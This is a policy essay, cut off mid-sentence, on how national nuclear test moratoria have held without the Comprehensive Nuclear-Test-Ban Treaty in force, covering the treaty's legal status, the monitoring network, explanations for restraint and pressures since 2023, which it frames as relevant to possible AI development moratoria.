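# Nuclear test moratoria without a treaty in force, and what they show about AI moratoria

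## The test ban treaty, the national moratoria and the monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, everywhere. It has never entered into force, so it is not yet binding law for the states that have ratified it, but testing has nearly stopped. States set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the five decades before the treaty opened for signature. Since then they have tested on ten occasions, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network. North Korea accounts for six of these, the last in 2017, and India and Pakistan for the other four, all in 1998.

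The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which did nearly all the earlier nuclear testing, have carried out no confirmed test explosion since 1996. Each has declared a moratorium that it can end by its own decision. No treaty in force requires these moratoria. Their reliability matters for AI policy too, because a halt to advanced AI development might also have to begin without a ratified treaty.

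### How the testing stopped

Earlier agreements had limited tests without ending them. A 1963 treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The lawyer David Koplow, quoted in *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?* (Evans, 2020), thought the treaty had barely slowed weapons development and had mainly moved the explosions underground. A US–Soviet treaty of 1974 then capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT.

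Talks on a complete ban began in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. India blocked the final text, mainly because it wanted a firmer commitment to disarm. Australia then took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three.

Some of the moratoria are older than the treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2008) recounts that President George H.W. Bush signed a law that suspended US testing for nine months from October 1992. Bill Clinton extended the suspension, and George W. Bush kept it although he did not pursue the treaty.

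| State | Last test | Start of the present moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1990, as the Soviet Union | 1991 |
| United Kingdom | 1991 | 1992 |
| United States | 1992 | 1992 |
| France | 1996 | 1996 |
| China | 1996 | 1996 |

Published dates for the moratoria vary. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, says the pause has held since 1992 for every power except China, but France resumed testing for a final series that ended in 1996. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, dates all five declared moratoria from the signing of the CTBT. Britain had been testing at the American site in Nevada, so the US suspension of 1992 closed that site to Britain too.

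### Why the treaty is not in force

Under Article XIV of the CTBT, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, which means formally consenting to be bound by it. The drafters chose the states that had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with power or research reactors. The treaty therefore cannot take effect without the countries most able to build a bomb, but any one of the 44 can delay it for everyone else.

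Thirty-five have ratified and nine stand in the way:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified. The US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999, two years after Clinton submitted it, as Medalia (2013), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, notes.
- Russia signed, ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving its signature in place.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed.

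Of the five powers, then, only France and the United Kingdom have ratifications that still stand.

The overall totals look far better, with the CTBTO counting 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of July 2026. The ratifications no longer include Russia's. Slightly older sources, such as Kimball (2025), *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, give 187 signatures because Tonga had not yet signed. It both signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* page. Tonga is not an Annex 2 state, so its ratification did not bring entry into force any closer.

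The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996; full text from the Centre for International Law) provides no way around its requirement that 44 states ratify it before it enters into force. Under Article XIV, the states that have ratified can hold conferences on how to speed up the remaining ratifications, but those conferences decide by consensus and cannot waive the requirement. Article VII allows amendments only after entry into force, so members cannot use one to relax the 44-state rule until all 44 have ratified. Even then, a single negative vote defeats an amendment.

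### Four kinds of commitment

People often use "the test ban" as a single name for four kinds of commitment, which differ in who can end them and in what happens after they end.

Under Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. If the CTBT were in force, a state could still withdraw under Article IX if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it would be the sole judge of that. But it would have to give the other parties and the UN Security Council six months' notice, with its reasons in writing. If it tested before the notice ran out, it would be in breach, and the other parties could suspend its rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures against it or take the matter to the United Nations. Entry into force would mostly add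 warning time and an agreed procedure for responding to a breach.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a weaker duty. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". Kimball and Rusten both treat this as a legal obligation on the signatories of the CTBT, and a nuclear test is probably the clearest example of such an act. But the exception is wide, because the duty lasts only until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party". Article 18 requires no notice period, reasons or particular wording, and does not define how clear the intention must be. A government that declines to seek ratification for now has not obviously renounced the treaty, but once a state has done so, a test would not breach this duty. For states that have ratified, the duty applies only if entry into force is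 not "unduly delayed". After thirty years, a French or British government could try to argue that the delay has released it from the duty.

A government that declares a unilateral moratorium can end it at any time without notice, and owes no explanation under international law. The practical consequences are political, since rivals may take the decision as permission to end their own moratoria. A state can bind itself under international law by a public promise if it intends to be bound, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its statements about ending atmospheric tests. But today's moratoria are hard to read as binding promises. Russian officials, for example, have said that theirs will last as long as the American one does, and a conditional promise like that looks more like a policy than a permanent undertaking.

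Some states have moratoria without having signed the treaty. *Nuclear Testing*, by Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, records that India and Pakistan have observed theirs since 1998 and that North Korea announced one in 2018. Article 18 would not apply if one of these three resumed testing. An American, Russian or Chinese test would end a moratorium and, unless the government had first renounced the treaty, also breach the Article 18 duty.

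A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. A government can violate a norm but cannot cancel it by announcement. A state that violates one faces criticism and perhaps diplomatic or economic consequences, depending on how other states react. A norm weakens when violations draw little reaction, or when enough states copy the violator. The CTBTO, whose job is to promote the treaty, is generous in describing the norm against testing as "firm and virtually unchallenged".

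Norms can become customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding. Such a rule can bind a state that never joined the treaty in which it first appeared. Evans finds general agreement that custom already forbids tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It remains uncertain whether custom also forbids underground tests, the only kind conducted in recent years.

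### The zero-yield standard

Article I of the treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The nuclear powers had to agree on how small an explosion counts. Early in the talks, they wanted the treaty to allow tests with a low yield (the energy a nuclear device releases), but they disagreed widely on what counted as low. Clinton first favoured a treaty of limited duration that allowed a small yield. In 1995 he switched to supporting one of unlimited duration that allowed no yield.

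The zero-yield standard prohibits tests that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. When a neutron splits a plutonium or uranium nucleus, the fission releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes an average of *k* new fissions, the material is subcritical when *k* is below 1, and the reaction dies out. At *k* = 0.9, 1,000 initial fissions lead to 1,000 / (1 − 0.9), or about 10,000, in total. When *k* is above 1, the material is supercritical and each generation of fissions is larger than the one before. At *k* = 1.5, fifty generations multiply the number of fissions by more than 600 million. A test can therefore meet the zero-yield standard even if some nuclei split, as long as the material stays subcritical.

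In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to shock plutonium or another weapons material, arranged so that it cannot sustain a chain reaction (*k* stays below 1). They learn how the metal behaves under pressure and how it has aged, which helps them judge whether existing warheads would still work. A hydronuclear test can push a device slightly past criticality and release a very small amount of nuclear energy. It is forbidden if it produces any nuclear yield (National Academy of Sciences, 2002). Computer simulations and explosive tests of weapon assemblies without fissile material remain lawful.

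Evans calls this line a loophole because nuclear-armed states can still maintain and improve their arsenals without an explosion. Iran made much the same complaint in the declaration it attached to its signature in 1996. The line is also hard to monitor. The treaty allows an experiment at *k* = 0.99 and bans one at *k* = 1.01, but at very low yields a distant seismometer may detect nothing in either case. Rusten suggests placing neutron detectors at the test sites, which could show whether an experiment had gone supercritical, but no such arrangement exists at present.

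All five powers accept the zero-yield reading, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). But the United States has accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, which both deny.

### How the monitoring system works

The International Monitoring System (IMS) already operates, although the treaty has not entered into force. The signatories set up the CTBTO in November 1996, formally as a temporary commission to prepare for entry into force. It now has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. More than 90 percent of the 337 planned IMS facilities are running.

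The network uses four technologies. Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground and are the main means of detecting underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound waves in the oceans, where sound travels far. Infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air that are too low in frequency for humans to hear, such as those from a large atmospheric explosion. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and they are the only stations that can provide direct evidence that an explosion was nuclear.

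The host countries own and operate the stations, and the data go to the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna. Analysts there work out where and when an event happened by comparing when its waves reached different stations. They also estimate its magnitude and depth. Many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill, so their depth alone shows that they weren't explosions. The shape of the signal also helps, because an explosion pushes outward in all directions while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so they produce different mixtures of waves. Every signatory has the basic figures within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion.

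Analysts may be able to establish from a strong seismic signal that something exploded, but they cannot tell from the signal alone whether it was a nuclear device or a large quantity of chemical explosive. To confirm a nuclear test, they need radioactive material that has escaped from the site and drifted to a station, and a well-sealed underground test may leak too little. The data centre supplies governments with measurements and analysis, and they draw their own conclusions. Even if the treaty were in force, member states would decide whether a violation had occurred.

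In a February 2026 statement quoted by Rusten, the CTBTO said the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear test at or above roughly 500 tonnes of TNT. That is one three-hundredth of the 1974 cap of 150 kilotons. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

The 500-tonne figure is a threshold for identifying events, and the network often registers much weaker ones. In June 2020, for instance, it recorded two tiny tremors in western China, twelve seconds apart, whose cause the CTBTO says it cannot establish with confidence from its data alone. The figure also refers to a test's apparent size, which a state can reduce by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. This technique, known as decoupling, weakens the seismic signal, so a test of more than 500 tonnes could look like a smaller one.

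### What has to wait for entry into force

Below the threshold, the treaty's answer is to ask questions and then go and look. Neither procedure is available yet.

The first is formal clarification. A party with a concern could raise it directly with the suspected state, which would have 48 hours to explain itself. The party could also go through the Executive Council, which will have 51 member states and will exist only once the treaty is in force. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the party could call for a meeting of the Council.

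The second is on-site inspection. Any party could request one on the basis of IMS data, its own technical intelligence or both. The Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. They could work for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension, and could drill if a majority of the Council agreed. The inspected state could shield secrets unrelated to the treaty but would have to make every reasonable effort to show that it had complied. A state that made a frivolous request could temporarily lose its right to ask for inspections.

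The deadlines are short partly because some of the radioactive gases that best reveal a nuclear test decay within days or weeks. They would also put pressure on a suspected state to respond quickly. Without the treaty in force, a government that suspects a small test can study the IMS data, consult its own satellites and sensors, and raise the matter through diplomats or in public. The accused state can reply when it likes or not at all, and the CTBT does not oblige it to admit inspectors.

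## Why the five nuclear powers have not tested

Any of the five powers could end its moratorium tomorrow without giving notice or facing inspectors, yet none has openly done so in thirty years. Writers on the subject mostly give four reasons: testing has become illegitimate, weapons laboratories no longer need it, a first test would free rivals to test too, and other countries would probably notice. These reasons imply different predictions about which states would test and when, so they can be checked against cases, including three in which states did test.

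### Testing as illegitimate

In *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations*, the lawyer Thomas Franck argued that powerful states obey rules nobody can enforce because a rule with enough moral authority exerts a "compliance pull", even with no treaty behind it. A former disarmament adviser to the New Zealand government, writing in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, finds this a compelling explanation of why the norm against testing has held. The adviser's main example is India, which rejected the CTBT but has not tested since 1998.

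If Franck's idea is right, states should refrain from testing even where they have no legal duty, deny tests rather than defend them, and face consequences when they break the norm. Much of the record fits these predictions. Russia and China deny the American accusations of secret tests, and neither claims a right to conduct small tests. *Fragile Consensus?* (Horschig 2025) recounts that in 2023 the United States invited the head of the CTBTO and outside experts to its Nevada site to show that it was keeping its pledge.

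Besides drawing criticism, new tests could weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries other than the nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons. Goodman and Mallin write in *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* that in 1995 the nuclear powers' promise to finish the test ban helped persuade those countries to extend the NPT indefinitely. In Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says*, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis calls the test ban "literally the bare minimum" that they expect in return, and thinks the NPT could collapse if testing resumed.

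But a government that cared only about its rivals would also deny its tests, because admitting one would give them a reason to test too. The denials therefore cannot show how much legitimacy matters on its own.

### Substitutes for explosions

Weapons scientists now use computers to model how a warhead's chemical explosives compress its plutonium and how the chain reaction then grows. They check the models against records of past explosions and subcritical experiments. *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding, 2026) argues that advanced nuclear states have long been confident that their weapons would go off. Their remaining questions are about small departures from the designed yield, which depend on how materials age and behave close to criticality.

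Marvin Adams, then the official in charge of maintaining the US stockpile, told visitors to Nevada that he could not imagine a technical problem for which a nuclear test would be the best solution. Kwong, who was among the visitors, adds in *Major Powers Stopped Nuclear Tests in 1998* (2024) that subcritical experiments provide more data on how weapons perform than full-scale tests do.

On this view, states with good laboratories and long test records should be content to stop testing, while newcomers should want to test. Britain and France fit this pattern well. France has invested heavily in simulation and dismantled its test facilities, and Britain works with France and the United States to keep its warheads reliable. The timing also fits, since France and China each carried out at least six tests shortly before signing the treaty, which Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos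 weapons laboratory, thinks left them better prepared for a ban than the United States was.

China's decision not to test is harder to explain this way. China has tested far less than the United States or Russia, and Horschig notes that tests could help it validate new warheads for missiles that carry several at once.

### The fear of freeing rivals

The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests according to *Experts* (Losey, 2025), or 1,030 according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. The difference of 24 matches the number of joint US–British tests in Nevada. The think tank counts 715 Soviet tests and only 45 Chinese ones. Experts whom Losey interviewed expected that if the United States tested again, other countries would also test and use the data to catch up.

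According to Kwong, a Russian test would probably prompt an American one, then a Chinese, an Indian and a Pakistani one. An Indian test could start a similar chain in the other direction. She proposes that states promise not to test first, which would ease the pressure on each of them to prepare for the others' tests. When she wrote, only Pakistan had made such a promise.

A government that reasons this way weighs what it would learn from its own tests against what it would lose if its rivals tested too. The United States already has a huge store of test data and would clearly lose more than it gained, but China may well gain more than it lost. Reciprocity therefore explains American restraint better than Chinese restraint, unless China worries more about what a new American testing programme would signal than about what American scientists would learn from it.

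Peters (2025), in *America Must Prepare to Test Nuclear Weapons*, rejects the whole argument. He sees no sign that Russia and China are refraining from testing because the United States is, and expects them to test whenever they think it useful. Russia's promise not to test as long as the United States doesn't suggests otherwise, but that promise is easy to make, and only an American test would show whether Russia means it.

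### The chance of being caught

A state that fears detection would probably avoid large tests but feel freer to carry out very small ones. The United States accuses Russia and China of carrying out such small tests. The monitoring network has detected North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which had an estimated yield of only 480 tonnes of TNT, according to Horschig.

Analysts disagree about whether a test small enough to hide would be worth carrying out. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes testimony by Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia National Laboratories. Robinson warned of "an intolerable disadvantage" if the United States kept to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. Schneider also cites an estimate that tests below 500 tons would let designers study how boost gas ignites. Boost gas is a small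 charge of hydrogen isotopes that fuse inside the bomb's first stage and greatly increase its power. If it fails to ignite, the weapon can be a dud.

Spaulding replies that tests barely past criticality add little for China, Russia or the United States, which all have the tools for subcritical experiments. He and Schneider are partly discussing tests of different sizes, since an explosion of a few hundred tons is far larger than one that barely exceeds criticality. Both could be right, and if so, the tests worth worrying about are the larger ones among those the network may miss.

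The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, announced on 30 September that it had set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled nuclear test.

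Detection deters a state from testing only if others would react, by condemning the test or, if they are rivals, by testing too. It therefore adds to the other explanations more than it competes with them.

### The moratorium that collapsed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. Like today's moratoria, this pause rested on separate national promises. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of October the Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons.

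Public opinion favored the pause. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific had contaminated islanders and a Japanese fishing crew, and protests against fallout had spread. Neither superpower could expect to test alone for long, which gave both a reason to hold back. But the negotiators had not agreed on a treaty text or on how to detect and inspect underground explosions, and no international monitoring network existed. Computers could not yet replace tests, and both superpowers were still developing new types of warhead.

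The collapse suggests that fear of a rival's tests is not enough to stop governments that badly want to conduct their own. It cannot show which missing factor mattered most, because all of them were missing at once.

### India and Pakistan

India had called for a test ban for decades but objected that this treaty set no timetable for disarmament and allowed subcritical experiments. Its opposition grew because the treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it. India proposed requiring any 65 ratifications instead, but failed to get the rule changed. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, declared that India would not sign while the rule remained, "not now, not ever". The former adviser writing in The Strategist had warned at the time that cornering India would make it more likely to test. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within three weeks.

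The norm did not prevent India's and Pakistan's tests, and reciprocity led one country to test after the other did. Both have since refrained from testing without signing an agreement to do so, although they have technical reasons to continue. K. Santhanam, who directed the site preparations for India's tests, conceded in 2009 that its hydrogen bomb had fizzled, according to a post in Arms Control Wonk's *India and Pakistan* collection. Horschig thinks that either country may need to test again to produce hydrogen bombs. If need alone determined whether countries test, at least India would probably have tested again by now.

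Testing can also bring economic penalties. The United States imposed economic sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998, though it had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. The Hyde Act of 2006 opened the way to American nuclear trade with India, but it withdraws that permission if India tests. India's restraint may therefore owe as much to trade, or to fear of a new round of testing with Pakistan and China, as to respect for the norm against testing.

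### North Korea

North Korea tested in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and again in 2017. It announced every test, so the risk of detection did not deter it. It needed to know whether its designs worked and had little data to use in place of new tests, which is when a state would be expected to test.

The UN Security Council responded to North Korea's tests with financial sanctions, travel bans and cargo inspections. Even China, North Korea's most important partner, objected, though it had its own reasons, since the explosions shook Chinese border towns and forced people out of schools and offices. The sanctions are imperfect evidence for the norm against testing, because the Council was also trying to stop North Korea's missile programme and to keep a country that had announced its withdrawal from the NPT from becoming an accepted nuclear power. A state without those other disputes might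 face weaker penalties for a test.

The norm did not restrain a government that wanted a proven weapon and would accept isolation to get it, but it did shape how others behaved. None of the five powers used that government's tests as an excuse to resume its own, and in 2016 they jointly reaffirmed their moratoria. *Nuclear norms under pressure* (Vieluf 2025) argues that a single violation can undo a set of norms if it becomes part of a broader pattern. No such pattern followed in this case.

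It is unclear why North Korea has not tested since 2017, but the reason does not seem to be that it accepts the norm against testing. Goodman and Mallin write that it has no formal, declared moratorium, despite its 2018 announcement, and it has since reopened its test site. In September 2026 it dismissed an international appeal to stop testing as a "grave political provocation", according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026).

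### Threats in place of tests

Horschig's study, which the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) published in April 2025, looks at what governments say about testing as well as what they do. She sorted statements and events into categories: unconditional threats to test, conditional threats (roughly, "if they will, we will"), reminders that a state could test, recommendations by people such as former officials, reactions to other countries' tests, allegations, and physical evidence of preparations.

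She counts six tests in this century, all North Korean, and at least 11 threats. Of the entries labelled as threats in her tables, seven are Russian (six of them conditional), four are North Korean, one comes from an anonymous American official in 2020, and none is Chinese. The labels are fairly coarse, since one of the North Korean entries concerns missile tests and a pre-emptive attack and does not mention a nuclear test.

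Horschig concludes that states now threaten to test more to influence other states than to prepare for technical work. Russia's nuclear signalling seemed strongest when its advance in Ukraine was slowing. But a state can also mean its threat literally, as North Korea did when it announced in early October 2006 that it would test and did so six days later.

The data reveal more about the purpose of threats than about any trend in them. The dataset is small, and the apparent increase comes largely from Russian statements in 2023 and 2024. The study also predates the American order of October 2025 to start testing nuclear weapons. At the time, Horschig had found no official mention of a return to testing in Donald Trump's second administration, and his nominee to lead the NNSA had told senators that he "would not advise testing".

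### The case for testing again

Some Americans think their country should resume testing. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, wrote in 2024 that Washington "must test new nuclear weapons for reliability and safety in the real world". The Japan Times (2024) reports that he also saw tests as a way to keep American weapons superior to those of China and Russia combined.

Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a more careful case. He grants that the existing weapons may not need a test. But the United States is building new warheads, and he thinks simulation has not been proven to be enough for them. He adds that adversaries might doubt weapons that American scientists trust. He also imagines a crisis in which a rival tests a nuclear weapon to intimidate Washington, and a president wants to test one in response to show resolve.

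Peters wants the Nevada site ready to test within six months of an order. He cites official estimates that preparing a test would take three years and warns that it could take longer. Horschig, using a 2017 government plan, gives six to ten months for a simple test with legal waivers, two to three years for a fully instrumented one and five years for a test to develop a new capability. A test that only showed resolve could therefore happen much sooner than one that taught scientists a great deal.

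*The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) adds that the youngest American warhead is 36 years old, while the computer models rely on data from Cold War tests of weapons with fresh plutonium. Peters quotes Hecker's view that scientists do not know how long the existing plutonium cores will remain acceptable.

The directors of the American weapons laboratories have been more confident. They must report every year on whether the programme that maintains the stockpile without tests is meeting its objectives, and according to Goodman and Mallin, they have certified that it is every year since 1996, most recently in September 2025. Spaulding argues that subcritical experiments are better suited to studying ageing than a one-off explosion, and that a test could weaken deterrence by making the United States appear to have lost confidence in its arsenal.

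Hecker's uncertainty about lifetimes is a real problem, but designers would learn little about other warheads by exploding one. The argument that new designs need testing is stronger, although Peters says only that they will "perhaps" need a test. Technical evidence can't settle the argument that testing would show resolve, because that depends on how adversaries would react. A test meant to impress China could also give it an excuse to run the tests it would learn most from.

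### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The Cold War ended, the treaty set a common standard, the monitoring network grew and the laboratories turned to simulation, all within about a decade. For thirty years, these four changes have mostly given the same five states reasons not to test. Nobody can work out from the states' record alone how much each reason contributes, or whether the restraint would survive without one of them.

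The reasons also support each other. Reciprocity depends on detection, because a state can respond to a rival's test only if it knows the test happened. A norm against testing is easy to respect when laboratories have little need to test. A government that fears a new round of tests has reason to call all testing illegitimate, whether or not it believes this.

An official in Washington who believes the American accusations that Russia and China are testing in secret will see less mutual restraint to protect and have less confidence that tests can be detected. The remaining reasons to hold back are that the United States does not need a test and that it would suffer politically for being the first of the five to resume openly.

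## How the restraint has weakened since 2023

All five moratoria officially remain in place, and none of the five powers has openly broken its own. But since 2023, Russia has revoked its ratification of the CTBT, Donald Trump has ordered a return to testing, and the United States has accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on a specific date. Some of these steps changed a state's legal position, while others mainly changed what governments expect their rivals to do.

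### Russia's de-ratification

Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the autumn of 2023, during its war in Ukraine. *Tried and tested*, a European Leadership Network paper by Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues (2025), reports that Russian officials wanted to restore "strategic parity" with the United States, which has never ratified the treaty.

Russia is still a signatory, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that it kept the domestic laws that implement the treaty. It also said it would keep its monitoring stations running and would test only if the United States tested first.

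The legal loss was limited because the treaty is not in force, so ratifying it had never made the ban itself binding on Russia. Russia still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can now end that duty more easily, just by making clear that it does not intend to join. The treaty is also further from entering into force, since it now lacks nine Annex 2 ratifications instead of eight.

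Russia's withdrawal of its CTBT ratification changed almost nothing in practice, and no confirmed Russian test followed. It did more to weaken expectations of restraint. Russia was the first state to withdraw a ratification of the treaty, and any other state could copy its argument about parity for as long as the United States has not ratified. The reaction was also mild. The European Union urged members of the NPT to "strongly regret" the withdrawal, but Mukhatzhanova and Alvira found the Non-Aligned countries reluctant to criticise Russia for it.

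### Trump's order and the American vote

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Testing would begin "immediately", according to Good Morning America's *Trump orders nuclear weapons testing ahead of high-stakes meeting with Xi* (2025).

Nobody seemed sure what Trump had ordered. The Pentagon does not run nuclear tests, as the correspondent Tom Bowman pointed out on the public radio station WYSO (2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, would carry them out. Trump might have meant missile tests, which the United States already conducts. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the announcement.

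Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave an official explanation in February 2026. In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, circulated as DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he said the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. His explanation identified the countries the United States wanted to equal but left open what it would do. An "equal" test could be a laboratory-scale experiment slightly past criticality or an explosion of several hundred tons.

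Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, reports that an internal NNSA planning document from February 2026 includes a goal to "execute the President's directive" on testing before the end of 2028. Nobody has defined what the directive requires, so it is too early to call 2028 the date of an American nuclear test. The deadline would leave time for one, though, since official estimates give two to three years for preparing a fully instrumented explosion. Kimball adds that the NNSA and the military command responsible for nuclear forces have reaffirmed that they see no technical or military need to test.

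American law does little to prevent a return to testing. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, explains that the legislation behind the US moratorium allows testing to resume if another state tests. SWP thinks the accusations against Russia and China might be used to justify doing so. Read literally, that condition was met when India tested in 1998, so the moratorium has long depended more on presidential choice than on statute.

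That same autumn, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the CTBT in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to Ajudeonu and colleagues, it had never voted against such a resolution before. Its delegation said the country "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and so could not support calls for ratification.

Russia responded similarly in November 2025, when Vladimir Putin told his officials to draft proposals for preparing a nuclear test. The officials repeated that Russia would test if the United States did. Two such conditional promises can prevent testing if both sides agree on whether anyone has tested. American officials say Russia already has, so in their view it has met the condition for an American test.

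### Whether the American signature still counts

A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose ends once the state makes clear that it will not become a party. The American statement of 2025 probably did not end that duty, because "not currently pursuing" ratification leaves room to pursue it later. The United States was much more explicit in 2002, when it formally told the United Nations that it did not intend to join the statute of the International Criminal Court and that its signature therefore created no legal obligations.

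American behaviour since the vote also suggests a continuing duty. DiNanno accused China of violating "test ban commitments", a charge that would be hard to sustain if signing a treaty without ratifying it created no obligations. In May 2026 the United States joined Britain and France in a statement on improving test monitoring so that nuclear-weapon states keep to "a zero-yield standard".

The United States was less consistent at that month's NPT Review Conference. American diplomats tried to remove language supporting the CTBT from the draft outcome, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). They failed, and the final draft stressed the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the treaty and uphold their moratoria. Yet the American delegate then said that his government had been ready to accept that draft (United Nations, *Review Conference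 Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). If the government had firmly decided never to join the treaty, it would have had reason to refuse the draft.

So the duty most likely survives. But the administration has already taken steps toward ending it, and could do so by sending the United Nations one clear sentence.

### The accusation against China

In his February speech, DiNanno also said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He said that China had used decoupling to hide them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests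 or experiments" in 2018.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details on 17 February. A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, part of the CTBTO's network, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, and Yeaw placed its source about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything other than a single explosion. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Yeaw would not say how large the test was or whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

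On the day of DiNanno's speech, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) reported that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the day the Americans had specified. Eleven days later Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the specified time. The statements are consistent because the network can record events that are too small for it to identify as nuclear tests. Both events were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which it can identify a test, and Floyd said that its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

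NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, analysed the signal independently. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their direction of travel, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Explosions often produce this pattern, but small earthquakes can look the same, particularly when only one station has good data. NORSAR also could not determine the location precisely. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

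China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and says that the United States is inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Li Song, its ambassador in Vienna, argued that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). It doesn't, because a test below the network's threshold could have gone unidentified. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China has not commented on the two tremors themselves.

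### How large the explosion could have been

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude. A formula they have long used for Soviet tests in the hard rock of Kazakhstan is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For a magnitude of 2.75 this gives about 0.005 kilotons, or five tons of TNT. This estimate is uncertain because a magnitude only 0.3 higher would mean two and a half times the yield, the rock also affects the result, and the formula comes from much larger explosions. The State Department puts the apparent yield at 10 tons, while Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that it was perhaps tens of tons. For comparison, the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996. The seismic waves from the weakest of those tests would have been about 140 times as large as the waves from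 this event.

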